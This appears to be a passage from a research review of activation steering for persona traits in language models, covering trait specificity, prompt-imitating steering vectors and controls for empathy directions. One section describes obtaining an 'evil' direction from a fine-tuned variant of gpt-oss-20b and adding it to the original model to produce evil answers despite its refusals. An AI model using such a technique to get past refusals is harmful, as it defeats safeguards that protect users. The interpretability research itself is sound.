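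It is less certain that each direction is specific to its trait. The study did not compare the directions with random vectors of the same length. In Qwen, the five most steerable traits were hyperbole, impoliteness, rigid adherence to protocol, hallucination and over-involvement with a patient. All of these depart from the behaviour developers train assistants to show, so a general push away from that behaviour might raise several of the scores. Steering with one trait's direction and scoring the answers for the other traits would help test this. If the impoliteness direction raised hyperbole as much as it raised impoliteness, the two directions would probably share a large component.

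Results for pairs of traits are compatible with such a component. The study added two directions at once for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen. In 40 pairs, all made up of steerable traits, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. Adding two directions that each point away from the assistant would double that component and might disrupt the answers, while a natural trait's direction might partly cancel it. But a simpler explanation is that natural traits are part of the model's usual behaviour and are harder to suppress.

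A trait that already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points, so the small gains for natural traits are not evidence that their directions fail. Subtracting the direction would be a better test, but the study did not do this systematically.

Natural traits also offer a way to test projection. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average activations under the positive and negative instructions, and $a_0$ the average with no instruction. With $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, the unsteered model's position is

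$$p = \frac{(a_0 - \mu_-)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

$p$ equals 0 at the negative average and 1 at the positive average. If the directions track traits, $p$ should be near 1 for natural traits and much lower for steerable ones. Sun and Zhang's model fits this pattern for one trait, since its altruism ratings and projections were both low without a prefix. The audit's activations would allow a much broader test.

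### When the model refuses to be evil

The standard procedure depends on the model following the role instruction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* could not extract a direction for evil from gpt-oss-20b. The model refused whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no evil responses to average on the positive side. The same procedure gave a usable direction in Qwen3-8B.

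If the refusals were kept, the positive side would contain refusals and the negative side ordinary helpful answers. Their difference would mostly represent refusal, and adding it might make the model decline more requests. The usual filter prevents this by discarding the refusals, but that leaves no data, so own-response replay needs a model that complies.

Shared-response and last-prompt-token readings don't have this requirement. Both would give a vector even if the model refuses, although the vector might contain the model's preparation to refuse as well as its representation of evil. A written-response contrast could use evil text from another source, with no role instruction.

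The study used a publicly available version of gpt-oss-20b fine-tuned to put completing a task ahead of honesty and consent. This version followed the evil instructions more often, with an average evil score of 55.6 under those instructions and 3.8 under the negative ones. The researchers extracted a direction from this version and added it to the original model, whose average evil score reached 61.6 at layer 14 with the highest steering coefficient.

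The spread around this average was 44.4 points. If this is a standard deviation, it is close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 100 with that average, $\sqrt{61.6 \times 38.4} \approx 48.6$, so most answers must have scored near 0 or 100. Steering seems to have made many answers clearly evil and left others almost unaffected, rather than making every answer moderately evil.

Some of the low scores came from refusals that began in the model's visible reasoning. The model identified that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. The system prompt in this test contained no instruction to be evil, so the model was not refusing to play a role.

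The result shows that a direction can produce evil behaviour in the original model even if that model does not obey evil instructions. The extraction method requires a model that obeys them, but a related model can be used for this. The direction must also do more than remove refusals, because one of the evil questions asks what to do after finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash, which an ordinary assistant would answer without refusing or being evil.

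It is less clear whether the direction matches the original model's representation of evil. Fine-tuning may have changed how the activations represent evil, and the direction still comes from a role instruction that the fine-tuned model followed. The study's claim is only about behaviour. Extracting a direction for an unrelated trait from the same fine-tuned model would show whether directions from that model tend to make the original model evil regardless of the trait. gpt-oss-20b also judged its own answers, so an independent judge would strengthen the result.

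### Imitating a prompt with dissimilar vectors

Even a vector that reproduces a prompt's effects on the activations may not match what the prompt does at each layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained steering methods to imitate prompts for traits such as sycophancy. A model first writes a response $y$ under a prompt with an instruction, $x'$. It then processes the same response under the original prompt, $x$, which has no instruction. At response token $i$, the effect of the instruction is

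$$\Delta_i = h_i(x', y) - h_i(x, y)$$

In this shared-response reading, the text shows the trait and the second condition has no persona, so the trait can contribute only what the text does not already produce.

The size of $\Delta_i$ was large at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could become more or less sycophantic, and small at many other tokens. An average over the response therefore combines tokens where the instruction matters a lot with tokens where it hardly matters.

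Heyman and Vandeputte compared the usual difference of means with methods trained to match $\Delta_i$. One adds a fixed vector at every layer, and another also adjusts the vector's strength at each token according to the current activation. The table gives the average trait score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, with every method adjusted to give answers as coherent as those from prompting.

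| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The trained methods matched or exceeded prompting in most cases, even though they had no role instruction in context. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely these methods imitated the activations produced by prompting by dividing the size of the error by the size of the instruction's effect. A value of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered.

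For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, both all-layer methods had low errors. From layer 10 onwards, the version with varying strength was closer to the original prompt than other sycophancy instructions were. These instructions ask for the same trait and a similar amount of role-following, so much of the difference between their activations on the same response must come from their wording.

The two methods added vectors that had low cosine similarity with each other, even at layers where both produced activations close to those from prompting. This can happen if, for example, one method adds (3, 0) at the first layer and (0, 1) at the second, while the other adds the same vectors in the opposite order. If the model passes the first addition on unchanged, both methods have added a total of (3, 1) after the second layer, although the vectors they add at each layer are at right angles.

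Unlike in the problem that Venkatesh and Kurapath raised, different vectors here produce nearly the same activations, not just the same behaviour. Each layer's vector only has to supply what the earlier layers have not. To understand what the prompt does at a given layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing its effect at that layer alone and leaving it in place at the others.

Similarity to $\Delta_i$ is also the wrong standard for judging a trait direction. Besides the trait, $\Delta_i$ includes the instruction's wording and the role-following component, because the second condition has neither. A direction that contained only the trait would therefore score worse than one that copied all three.

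### The instruction-removed control

Researchers can use the same two passes to test how much of a persona reading remains once the instruction is removed. This would help with the directions that Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* for three aspects of empathy: acknowledging feelings, interpreting the person's situation, and asking questions that explore it. For each aspect, they ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 100 existing peer-support replies that showed it and 100 that did not, then took the difference in activations at the final response token. This contrast is between written responses, but the two sets of replies answered different posts, so they may also differ in subject.

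Without a role instruction, adding any of the directions at layer 15 still raised the corresponding score in all three models. The direction for asking questions also lowered the scores for the other two aspects, so the directions were not fully specific.

Ha and colleagues then gave the models personas with prompts such as "You are a cynical person" and had them answer 200 posts. They ran the models on each answer with the persona prompt still in context, averaged the activations over the response tokens, and compared these averages with those for "You are a person".

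The cynical persona lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 2, but no persona changed the cosine with the corresponding direction by more than 0.055. These two numbers are on different scales, and a cosine with a whole activation is likely to change little because most of the activation has nothing to do with the persona. Only about 3% of the squared length of the persona's effect on the activation lay within the subspace of all three directions, which is a more useful measure.

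The 3% captured is still about 40 times what a random three-dimensional subspace would capture in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The other 97% could come from the response's topic and style, the wording of the persona prompt, role-following, or aspects of the persona unrelated to empathy. The directions were also read from the final token, while the persona activations were averaged over token positions.

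The missing control is to process each persona's answer again without the persona prompt. Let $P$ be the persona prompt, $N$ the same prompt without any persona sentence, and $p$ and $n$ the answers the model writes under each. Then

$$h(P,p) - h(N,n) = [h(P,p) - h(N,p)] + [h(N,p) - h(N,n)]$$

The first bracket is what the instruction adds when the text stays the same, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's experiment. The second is what the text alone changes when neither pass includes the instruction. The equation is exact, and the first bracket includes any interaction between instruction and text. One can project the whole difference and the second bracket onto the same empathy direction and compare them.

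| Shift with the instruction | Shift after removing it | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The text is enough to produce the shift, through the trait or a style that accompanies it |
| Large | Near zero | The shift depends on the instruction, through wording, role-following or a disposition the text does not reveal |
| Small | Large | The instruction and the text have opposite effects that partly cancel |
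| Small | Near zero | The direction does not capture what the persona changed in the text |

Ha and colleagues found small shifts, so the last two rows apply to most of their personas. For example, a cynical answer might lower the projection by 0.20 while the instruction raised it by 0.15, leaving a shift of -0.05. Then the direction would track cynicism well in a model with no role instruction, but the existing measurement would not have shown this. If the shift stayed near zero without the instruction, that would strengthen the conclusion that personas change empathy mostly outside these directions.

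Removing the instruction could also change the 3% figure. Suppose the persona's effect has a squared length of 100, with 3 inside the empathy subspace. If the instruction accounts for 60 of the remaining 97, and its part is at right angles to everything else, removing that part would leave 3 out of 40, or 7.5%.

Hundia and colleagues removed the system prompt before they built directions from responses, which shows that the procedure is practical. It requires one more pass over each answer and no new text. But it cannot separate the trait from style, because the answers still differ in both. A cynical answer may also be unlikely from a model without a persona prompt, so the second pass could add a signal of how unexpected the answer is.

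For a stricter test, researchers could fine-tune a model to be cynical, then run it and the original model over the same neutral answer with no role instruction. Both models would read identical text, so only the change in weights could cause a difference in the projection. Training a third model on equally unusual but kind answers would help show whether the difference came from cynicism or from fine-tuning in general.
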